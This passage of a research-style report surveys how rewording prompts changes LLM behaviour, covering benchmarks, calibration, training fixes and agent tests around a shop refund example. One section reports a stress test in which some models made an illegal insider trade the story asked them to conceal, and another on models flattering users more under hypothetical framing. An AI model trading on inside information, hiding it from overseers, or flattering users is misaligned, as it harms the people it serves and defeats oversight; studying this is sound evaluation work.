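| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Run-to-run variation can't explain a gap of 20 points. A second set of responses to "Answer using exactly N words" had a compliance rate of 49.2 percent, almost the same as the first. Another wording, "Use no word count except N", lowered compliance even further, to 18.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth among the 11 models.

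"Your answer should have no length other than N words" lowered compliance by 12 points, even though all five people who judged the wordings agreed that it required exactly N words. Some of these sentences are arguably awkward, though, and "avoid" may sound more like a preference than a rule.

There is also no simple rule for authors to learn, such as avoiding negatives. The double negative "Do not fail to" did no harm. In a test with nine models, a plain positive sentence that put the number at the end reduced compliance from 55 to 37 percent. When the task was to produce JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording scored 20.6 percent and the positive wording 13.1 percent.

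Requiring an exact word count probably makes the effect look large, because an answer one word too long counts as a complete failure. When Zhan and colleagues accepted answers of 8 to 12 words, compliance was 89 percent with the positive wording and 81 percent with the "avoid" wording. The shop's $50 limit is also a sharp threshold, although comparing two amounts is easier than counting words while writing them.

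### Phrasing and the particular case

The brittleness score doesn't distinguish between a phrasing that is worse on every question and one that helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose the model in the worked table got question 3 right under phrasing A instead of phrasing D. The brittleness score would still be 0.375, but the phrasings would score 75, 50, 50 and 25 percent. A developer could then choose phrasing A and do at least as well on every question as with any other phrasing. No phrasing in the original table allows this, because A is better on question 2 and D is better on question 3.

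Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measured which of these patterns real models are closer to:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst phrasings' averages) / (average gap between the best and worst results on one example)

In the original table, the phrasings have the same average. They differ by 1 on two questions and by 0 on the others, so the average gap per question is 0.5. The interaction fraction is therefore 1. In the rearranged table, the gap between the phrasings' averages and the average gap per question are both 0.5, so the fraction is 0.

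Across 11 datasets and four models, the fraction averaged 54 percent. It exceeded 70 percent on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On HellaSwag, where the model completes a description of an everyday event, it was 15 percent, because a few phrasings did badly on nearly every example. The fraction was lower in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one (41 versus 66 percent), and slightly lower in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one (53 versus 57 percent).

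The 54 percent is a ratio of gaps rather than a share of variance, so it can't be combined with the brittleness score, although Sadrieh describes it as a share of the variability for each example. It also tends to rise with the number of phrasings, since each one is another chance for an example's result to change. If every phrasing had an independent 10 percent chance of failing on each example, 41 percent of examples would have mixed results with five phrasings and 79 percent with 15. ANLI had 15 phrasings and HellaSwag had five, which may explain part of the difference between them.

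The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Sadrieh had trained them further for the study. The main score measured how much of the expected answer's wording appeared in the response, so some good answers with different wording may have scored too low. The models ran at temperature zero, so sampling noise is not a concern.

The interaction matters much more for a single action than for an average. Let a be the variance in how well phrasings work overall, c the variance from the interaction between phrasings and cases, and r the run-to-run variance. With N cases, V phrasings and R runs of each combination, these contribute the following to the variance of the average score:

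a/V + c/(N × V) + r/(N × V × R)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version that also includes the difficulty of the cases and the choice of model. Suppose that a, the contribution from a phrasing's overall quality, is 0.001, and c, the contribution from the interaction between phrasing and case, is 0.04. For one phrasing tested on 200 cases, the interaction contributes 0.0002, a fifth as much as overall quality. For one action under one phrasing, it contributes the full 0.04, 40 times as much as overall quality.

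Messing's results on MMLU seem to contradict Brittlebench. Phrasing and its interactions accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four phrasings. This is partly because Messing analyzed the average over 200 questions, where most of the interaction cancels out, while the brittleness score concerns individual answers. Messing's four phrasings were also cleaner than text full of typos. A fifth phrasing omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the program cut off many responses before the model gave an answer. Messing excluded this phrasing because it changed the answer format. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance to 70 percent.

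The effect of a phrasing depends on the case, which weakens the reply that authors can learn a model's quirks. Knowing the quirks helps an author avoid phrasings that are generally worse, but to predict what the shop's agent will do with a particular order, the author would also need to know how the phrasing affects that kind of order.

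## Why models respond to wording, and whether training can stop it

Prompt authors could predict behavior from the text if the effects of wording followed simple, learnable rules, and they could wait for better models if the effects were a temporary defect. Researchers have proposed several causes, and knowing some of them would help an author more than knowing others.

### Biases toward certain answers

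The best-understood cause applies when a model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Sadrieh recounts that Zhao and colleagues changed GPT-3's accuracy by reordering film reviews, and that they identified three biases. A model may favor the most common answer among the worked examples, the answer in the last examples, or an answer that is a common word. Reordering the examples can change which answer comes last, and therefore which answer the second bias favors.

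Zhao and colleagues measured the combined bias by giving the model an empty case, such as "N/A", and then corrected for that bias. Suppose a shop's model must choose "refund" or "forward". When the order is "N/A", it gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and "forward" 0.3. For a real order, it gives "refund" 0.6 and "forward" 0.4. Dividing each probability by its value for the empty case gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "refund" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "forward", so the corrected choice is "forward".

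Such a bias could help explain why the best phrasing depends on the case. A wording that pushes the model toward "refund" changes the answer only where the model was nearly undecided. This corrects the answer for some orders that deserve a refund but introduces errors for some that don't.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer correction, Batch Calibration, which estimates the bias from a batch of real cases. The tests covered eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters, on 52 tasks with ten formats each. The correction raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread between formats on six. However, it assumes that the answers are fairly evenly balanced. When the researchers made one answer correct 90 percent of the time, as it would be for a shop that forwards nine orders in ten, Batch Calibration's performance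 fell more than that of the other methods.

### Shared words and shared meaning

A second explanation concerns the hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model and that each layer updates. Two prompts with the same meaning would ideally produce similar hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) compared these states in small models that played text-based games. The models received the same situations in four formats, including a plain list, XML-style tags and ordinary prose. The states depended strongly on the format, and Sadrieh summarizes the result as models grouping prompts by shared words more than by meaning.

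This would explain why a harmless rewording can change an answer, but it doesn't give a prompt writer a rule to follow. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) provides a small example. It tested Llama-3.2-3B on counting repeated items, using five phrasings of the instruction. The correct answer was 10. Two phrasings produced 10, two produced 8 and one produced 14.

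The study then checked which digit string the hidden state favored as it entered layer 26, which helps write the answer. It favored 10 under the phrasing where the model answered 14, and also under one where the model correctly answered 10. Under the other phrasing that produced the correct answer, it favored 8. So the number favored at that point did not determine whether the final answer was correct. The study gives separate figures for each phrasing because no single mechanism explained all the results.

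### The Taylor-expansion account

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how far its output can move between equivalent prompts. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two such prompts produce at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in log probability as slope times distance:

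log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log π, lists how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product on the right can't be larger than the two lengths multiplied together. To the same approximation, this gives an upper bound:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

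If the gradient has length 0.05 and the states are 10 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, and the probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Under this bound, two equivalent prompts will get nearly the same output if the model gives them nearly the same hidden state, or if its output barely depends on the state.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities, the distance between equivalent prompts and the gradient, in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

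Some predictions matched the results. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound were also more sensitive on an existing measure. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. Brittlebench also found that typos reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

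The account has several weaknesses. A high upper bound permits a large difference without implying one. A first-order approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu also scaled the image classifier's states to a standard length before comparing them but didn't do this for the language models, so some of the growth may come only from the states getting longer.

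Some templates ended with "Answer:", which prompts for a letter, and others ended with the last option. Liu and Chu looked only at the next token, so part of the difference may also come from the same problem that affects log-likelihood scoring.

Partway through a run on one prompt, Liu and Chu also replaced the model's hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, three quarters of the way through. These results confirm that the difference passes through the hidden state, which must be true in any model because the output depends on nothing else. Replacing the final state would always remove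 the difference completely.

Even if the account is right, it is of little use for predicting behavior from text, because calculating the bound requires running both prompts through the model and having access to its internal numbers.

### Wording as a clue

Wording is also good evidence of what kind of text a model is continuing. Legal phrasing suggests a contract, for example, and sloppy phrasing a chat message. A model could treat two equivalent instructions differently because they seem to come from different sources. Faghih and colleagues similarly suggest that different wordings activate different associations from training, though they don't test this.

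If wording works as a clue, people should be able to guess the direction of its effects. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked three small models whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A prompt that emphasized contradiction raised the share of contradictions that Mistral-7B recognized from 19 to 45 percent, and Qwen3-4B's share from 81 to 97 percent. But a prompt that emphasized support slightly lowered Mistral's recognition of support. Because the prompts openly differed in emphasis, the result is better evidence about predicting the effect of a changed request than about predicting the effect of a harmless rewording.

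The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models choose a particular answer when the prompt asserts it. The effect was positive under all three wordings tested, but its size was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points. In a separate test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, one paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the asserted answer from 71 to 4 percent.

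The most encouraging evidence for prompt writers comes from *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants. Prompts tended to be more stable when they used technical terms from the relevant field and gave explicit instructions. Prompts with higher average scores also varied less, though that may be partly because scores near 100 percent have little room to vary. This advice is easy to follow and helps people write more stable prompts, but it doesn't help them predict what an agent will do when a prompt is unstable.

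### Predicting which rewording fails

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether various methods could predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model's answer would be correct. To build their dataset, PromptSET, they took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, had language models write nine rewordings of each, and had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo answer every version.

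Asking a model to predict whether a prompt would succeed worked badly. On TriviaQA, Llama predicted success for 98 percent of the prompts that led to a correct answer, but also for most of the others, and its predictions were right about half the time. A classifier trained on thousands of the questions was right 66 percent of the time. The reported figures imply that a little under half of the prompts succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right more than half the time.

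On HotpotQA, the most accurate method was right 71 percent of the time. The results imply that only about 11 percent of these prompts succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89 percent of the time. The method still found some signal, since about 22 percent of the prompts it marked as likely successes succeeded, twice the overall rate.

Even these modest scores may overstate how well anyone can predict the effect of wording, because a method could score above chance by recognizing hard questions and ignoring phrasing. A fairer test would give the method two versions of a question, one that worked and one that failed, and have it pick the one that worked. When Cao and colleagues had ChatGPT choose between phrasings in a similar way, it did no better than guessing.

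Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. One replaced "At which city" with "At which geographical location" in the question "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" The model gave an answer about the rivers' confluence in Sudan, which counted as wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. A careful reader might have foreseen that the broader wording would lead to a different answer.

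Models did better on rewordings closer to the original, and Razavi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar questions in training. If so, familiar phrasing would be safer, but an outsider can't check what a model has seen. The more distant rewordings may also have changed the meaning more.

Rules an author learned from one model might not apply to the next. FormatSpread had already shown that good layouts transfer poorly between models. In Sadrieh's data, the best template for training one small model was also the best for another on only about 30 percent of datasets. With roughly six templates per dataset, they would agree by chance on at least 16 percent.

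### Voting over several wordings

A developer who can't predict the effect of wording can try to average it out. *Mind Your Format* (2024) proposed running each case under several templates and combining the model's probabilities. Using five templates reduced the variation in most of its tests but required running the model five times per case. Smaller sets of templates sometimes did worse because they happened to include a poor one.

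Seleznyov and colleagues ran into the same problem. Averaging probabilities reduced the spread between formats on four of their eight models but lowered accuracy, apparently because one bad format could pull down the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, then leading models, they counted votes instead, so a bad format had only one vote however confident the model was. Even without voting, these models were steadier than the small ones, though their accuracy still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues report that voting narrowed the spread on 19 of 20 tasks, and by more than 44 percent on nine of them.

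*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if an odd number of models vote, and more than half of them give the same answer to every version of an input, the vote also gives that answer for every version. The proof also works for one model under several templates.

Without such a majority, the benefit depends on how close the case is. The table assumes that the developer picks wordings at random and compares two single wordings, then two votes of five wordings each.

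| Share of wordings that give the more common answer | Two single wordings disagree | Two votes of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% |

Voting therefore helps least on close cases like the discounted $60 order. It also makes the agent more consistent without showing a reader which answer will win. *Beyond Magic Words* (2026) instead proposes searching in advance for a prompt whose paraphrases all produce similar behavior, so that only one prompt is needed at run time.

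### Training models to ignore wording

Ordinary training can make sensitivity worse. When Aissi and colleagues trained small models on household tasks using one presentation of the game, two succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, compared with at most 45 percent before training, but their success dropped when the same information was presented in another form. Varying the wording during training does not reliably fix this. When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on varied formats, accuracy rose, but its spread across formats narrowed significantly on only one model and widened on another.

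In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several kinds of training on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. Training on many templates helped the smallest models. Llama-3.2-1B's score under its worst templates rose from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the expected answer. But with every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained 40 to 57 percent of the average score.

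One of the methods was consistency training, which adds a penalty when equivalent prompts lead to different output probabilities:

loss = error on the answers + λ × JSD

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. On the kinds of task used in training, training with this penalty gave both Llama models the most consistent outputs of any method. On unfamiliar tasks the advantage disappeared, and Llama-3.2-1B's outputs were less consistent than under any other method that trained on several templates.

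Another method, contrastive training, makes the hidden states of equivalent prompts more alike and those of different cases less alike. This should reduce sensitivity if the cause is that hidden states are grouped by shared words. The training did separate the states by meaning, but mainly when the text included the correct answer, which a model doesn't have in actual use. Sadrieh then applied the same training to the prompt alone. The hidden states became much better organized by meaning, but neither of the two models tested became steadier, and one became less accurate.

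This counts against the idea that organizing hidden states by meaning is enough to remove sensitivity. Aissi and colleagues had better results from contrastive training, which made their agents more robust to new presentations. But they tested the agents in their training environments, whereas Sadrieh used new tasks, so the benefit may not extend far beyond the training tasks.

Sadrieh's own proposal starts from how training changes a model. For each phrasing, the training software calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two of the five phrasings gave opposite directions for 57 percent of the parameters. If the directions were random, the figure would be 94 percent, so the phrasings mostly agreed. Averaging the changes still made the update about a fifth smaller.

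The proposed fix first drops the smallest 20 percent of the changes for each phrasing. For each parameter, it then chooses the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If the changes for three phrasings are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the ordinary average is +0.2 and the new average is +0.4.

This roughly halved the variance of each example's score across phrasings in the two smallest models. It also lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B. The measure may overstate the improvement because it leaves out examples that the model gets wrong under every phrasing. A model that goes from sometimes wrong to always wrong on an example would appear to improve. Sadrieh examined six unstable examples and found that the new model gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of them, including one where that answer was wrong.

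The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suspects that this was the reason. But neither small model was trained with LoRA, so the reason could also be size. The larger models were steadier anyway, with less than half the variance of the small ones under the best methods.

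The problem seems to shrink slowly as models improve. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was less sensitive to wording than small models, but in 2026, rewording a word-count rule still changed how often models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 followed it. None of the specialized training methods has had a controlled test on models of that size.

A model that learns to ignore differences in wording may also ignore small edits that matter, such as changing "under $50" to "over $50". Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same output to similar instructions, and only the ordinary training on correct answers teaches it when the outputs should differ. The contrasting prompts in Sadrieh's version of contrastive training contain a different case rather than a slightly different instruction. To guard against missed edits, a developer would need to train the model on pairs of nearly identical instructions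 that require different actions.

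## Whether the effect carries over to agents following instructions

Most experiments on wording have used test questions with one right answer. The shop's agent receives its rules at the start and has to apply them throughout conversations in which it looks things up and spends money. Wording could matter more for such an agent than it does on a test, because a different choice early on can change everything after it, or less, because the agent can sometimes correct its mistakes.

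### Ten versions of one request

Meeting a stated constraint is closer to the shop's case than answering a science question. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or an answer in JSON. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a language model to write nine related prompts for each request. They tested 46 models on the enlarged benchmark, which they call IFEval++. Their score gives a model credit for a case only if it passes every version:

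reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise

The average over the 541 cases is the share in which the model passed all k prompts. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in only 78.4 percent of cases, a relative fall of 18.3 percent. If each prompt independently had a 4.1 percent chance of failure, GPT-5 would have passed all ten in 66 percent of cases (0.959¹⁰). The actual score is higher because its failures cluster in certain cases. The clustering is more obvious in the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which passed 58.0 percent of the originals and all ten prompts in 22.2 percent of cases. If its failures were independent, it would have passed all ten in 0.4 percent of cases.

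Some requests are hard however the author words them, and a developer can find many of those by testing one wording. But wording also affects the result. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9 percent because, in 95 of the 541 cases, it passed the original prompt but failed at least one of the others.

Rewording explains only some of those 95 cases, because six of the nine added prompts change the request. Of those six, three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, and three alter the constraint or the task, for example by changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The table shows how GPT-5 did with each kind.

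| Prompts that GPT-5 had to pass | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% |
| The original and three rephrasings | 90.4% |
| The original and three with a changed constraint or task | 88.7% |
| The original and three with an added requirement | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

Three rephrasings together lowered the score by 5.5 points, or about 30 cases, and a single rephrasing lowered it by 2.6 points. Some of that drop is probably due to chance. Dong and colleagues turned off random sampling by default, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. So GPT-5 might also fail at least once in four runs of the original prompt.

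This result is more encouraging for predicting behavior from instruction text than the headline figure suggests. When the constraint was clear and checkable, rephrasing the request seldom caused a strong model from 2025 to go from passing to failing. But the program checked only that constraint, so the rest of the response could have changed a great deal.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is less reassuring. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 48 requests with a word limit, varying the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. Any answer that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so a reader wouldn't expect the looser limit to be harder to meet. This isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the request itself changed slightly.

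Dong and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts a model would follow. They asked two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to rate their own chances of following a prompt from 0 to 9 before responding. When comparing a prompt the model followed with one it didn't, the ratings favored the followed prompt 55 percent of the time for one model and 52 percent for the other, where chance is 50 percent. A simple classifier using the model's hidden state was right 76 percent of the time for both. The hidden state therefore contains some information about whether the model will follow a prompt before it responds, but the prompt's author can't see it.

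Giving models more computation for reasoning usually made them more reliable, especially GPT-5-mini, although it made Qwen3-32B less so. Dong and colleagues read the reasoning and found models inferring what the user wanted and adapting their answers to it, which they believe made the models more reliable. If they are right, part of the reliability needed to predict behavior from instruction text would come from inferring intent, which is awkward for the literalist. Their explanation is plausible because a model that infers the author's intent can reach the same answer from several wordings. However, the evidence is only an informal reading of the models' reasoning, and the task was to meet explicit constraints, where literal compliance and inferred intent rarely conflict.

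### Agents with reworded tasks

None of those models had to act, but Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they took the 165 questions in the validation set, which require web searches, files and code. From τ-bench, they took 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. In these tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policy and changes bookings. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the right state. They ran each task five times as written and in five paraphrases.

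Their measure of prompt robustness is the share of its success that an agent keeps after rewording:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

They measured tolerance of tool faults the same way, after making some tool calls time out or return errors. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 models, while all but one scored at least 0.95 for fault tolerance. The table, based on the researchers' website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores for two older models and four from the first half of 2026.

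| Model | GAIA, reworded | GAIA, tool faults | τ-bench, reworded | τ-bench, tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 1.00 | about 0.84 | about 0.90 |

GPT-5.5 was clearly more consistent than GPT-5.2, and the 2026 models generally did well. But an agent that scores 0.84 still fails about one in six of the tasks it would otherwise complete when somebody rephrases them.

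Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle tool faults better than reworded instructions. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because few of the faults reach the agent. Faults occur on 20 percent of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 percent. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The rewording affects the whole task.

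GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which imitate hurried typing with abbreviations, fragments and typos. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o turned it into a casual question about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to identify the city. Other paraphrases may have dropped a detail. More importantly for the shop, the changes affect what the user asks for and how the simulated customer talks, but not the wording of the airline's policy, which is the counterpart of the refund line.

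The τ-bench scores are also coarse. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82 percent of the original tasks, so its score of 0.84 corresponds to between three and four tasks out of 26.

A perfect prompt robustness score, like a stable test average, can hide losses on some tasks behind gains on others. The formula also caps the score at 1, which hides any improvement. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a prompt robustness of 1.000 for a model that solved 20.5 percent of the tasks. The model had few successes to lose, and the score doesn't measure whether it failed in the same way each time.

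Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording hurts performance more on GAIA because its tasks are open-ended. An airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same actions. An agent on GAIA that reads a question differently may start a different web search and build on whatever it finds. This explanation fits the results in the table for Claude 3 Haiku and both OpenAI models, but not for Claude Opus 4.7, which lost more on τ-bench, or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost about the same on both.

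The repeated runs of the original tasks show how much agents vary with no rewording at all. If an agent succeeds on a share p of the runs of a task, its outcome consistency for that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs per task, that means two runs of the same task had different results about a quarter of the time. On τ-bench, where it averaged 0.83, they differed about a tenth of the time. So on open-ended tasks, run-to-run variation may make the result of a single run harder to predict than wording does.

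The study also scores agents for "predictability", which in this report's terms would be misleading. It has nothing to do with reading the instructions. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded, and compare the answer with the result:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

Here confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a predictability of 0.84 and an accuracy of 79.5 percent. An agent with the same accuracy that always reported 79.5 percent confidence would also score 0.84, but its confidence would not help identify the failed tasks. GPT-5.5 ranked its own work a little better than that, giving the success higher confidence in 72 percent of pairs of one success and one failure. This could help a business decide which finished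 cases to review, but the agent reports its confidence only after it has acted, for example by issuing a refund.

### Breaking a rule under temptation

Success rates don't show whether rewording can make an agent break a rule it would otherwise follow. In late 2025, researchers tested this on seven models with a story about insider trading. In the story, the model is a trading agent for a firm in financial trouble. It receives a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a warning that management would be unhappy if anyone found out it had traded on inside information. The researchers wrote 36 variants of the story with different names, punctuation or phrasing, including some complete rewrites, and ran each 300 times.

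Three models never made the illegal trade under one version of the prompt but made it in 70 to 88 percent of runs under another. The clearest evidence comes from changing the firm's name, which is no reason to trade or not to trade. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 43 percent of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88 percent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs for each name, chance would move each figure by only about 6 points either way.

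The complete rewrites are harder to interpret because at least one changed the meaning as well as the wording. The original said a stock would "skyrocket" after a merger, but the rewrite said it would "jump significantly" after an acquisition, which makes the crime less tempting. Changes to the wording had larger effects than changes to names or formatting, but some of the difference may come from models responding to changes in meaning like this one.

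GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the trade under every version. That is encouraging, but the calculation for the shop's clean runs applies here too. If the 37 versions were a random sample of the ways to tell this story, these refusals would still be compatible with about 8 percent of versions leading to a violation every time. All 37 also tell the same story. The four models that broke the law did so more often under the original version than under the variants on average, possibly because the original had been published years earlier and they had seen it in training.

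A five-day project in mid-2026 covered more models and more kinds of behavior, with much less data on each. Its researchers tested 14 models for honesty, flattery and attempts to persuade people. They wrote 26 variations of each of seven prompts and ran every variation four times. They did not find that more capable models were steadier or that changes of tone or framing mattered more than typos, though they had expected both. Most effects were noisy, and an effect in one model usually did not appear in another.

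Four runs provide little evidence. If a model lies half the time whatever the wording, there is a 12.5 percent chance that four runs will be all lies or all honest. Even so, in the flattery test almost every model's behavior changed more when the researchers varied the prompt than when they repeated it. Presenting the question as hypothetical consistently made models flatter users more. The effect was weaker in more capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for most of that trend. Posing a hypothetical question is also arguably a different request from posing a real one.

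Both tests are small and informal, and neither is enough to estimate how often rewording makes agents break rules. The insider-trading test is good evidence that it can happen, at least in models that already break the rule sometimes. The later project found no pattern, which could mean that the effects are idiosyncratic or just that it had too few runs to find one. Both tests also changed the situation or the user's message, while the shop wants to know what happens when it rewrites its own rule.

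### What happens over many steps

An agent also has many more chances than a test-taker to do something different. Suppose it makes 100 choices in a run, and a rewording gives each of them a 1 percent chance of coming out differently, independently of the others. The chance of at least one different choice is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose a change in the wording of a prompt has a 1 percent chance of altering each choice an agent makes, independently of the others. The chance that it alters at least one choice is about 10 percent over ten choices and over 99 percent over 500. So even if wording had only a tiny effect on each step, nobody could predict every step of a long run by reading the prompt.

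Many different choices lead to the same result, such as looking up the customer before the order instead of after it, or searching again because the first search found nothing useful. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to use similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. When Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated a task on GAIA, turning one run's sequence of actions into another's meant changing, adding or removing steps equal to 39 percent of the longer sequence, on average. Yet two runs both succeeded or both failed about nine times in ten. If only one different choice in 20 affects the result, the 63 percent in the example falls to about 5 percent.

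The assumption of independence probably doesn't hold either. The software sends the system prompt again at every step, so a phrase that influences one decision can influence every later decision of the same kind. Different choices would then cluster in some runs, much as GPT-5's failures clustered in some requests. In the extreme case, 1 percent of runs would contain all the different choices, and the other 99 percent would contain none. For the shop, a phrase that affects which amount the agent compares with $50 wouldn't matter for ordinary orders but would repeatedly cause the same error with discounted ones. Repeated errors would be bad for those customers, but easier to find by testing than errors scattered at random.

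An early difference can also make later ones more likely, as it may on GAIA, because the agent then works from different information. Whether this does lasting harm depends on what the agent can undo. It can repeat a search or correct a draft, but it may not be able to recover money sent to a customer. If a run of 100 steps includes three actions that can't be undone, and each has a 1 percent chance of coming out differently, the chance that at least one does is about 3 percent.

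The shop could therefore ignore most of the run and try to predict only whether the agent will refund an order or forward it. The instructions give more information about that decision than about the order of database lookups. But a lookup that seems harmless can still determine that decision. An agent that happens to open the payment record first will see $45, and may issue the refund without seeing the order total of $60.

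## Whether an error can be traced to a line of the instructions

The shop can sometimes trace a refund error that it could not have predicted from the prompt. After the error, it has a record of the order, the customer's messages and what the database returned, and it can rerun the same case as often as it likes.

### Removing the line

Suppose the agent sometimes refunds a regular customer's $70 order without approval, and the shop suspects that the line "Be generous with loyal customers" is the cause. To test this by ablation, the shop replays the order the same number of times with and without the line and compares the failure rates.

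If the agent makes the error in 20 percent of runs with the line and 10 percent without it, a few runs won't show the difference. The number of runs that each version needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 runs of each version. Large effects need far fewer runs to detect. If deleting the line cut the failure rate from 90 to 10 percent, ten runs of each version would usually be enough.

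A fall from 20 to 10 percent means the line accounts for about half of these refunds. The shop still can't tell whether the line caused a particular customer's refund, and it hasn't explained the other half.

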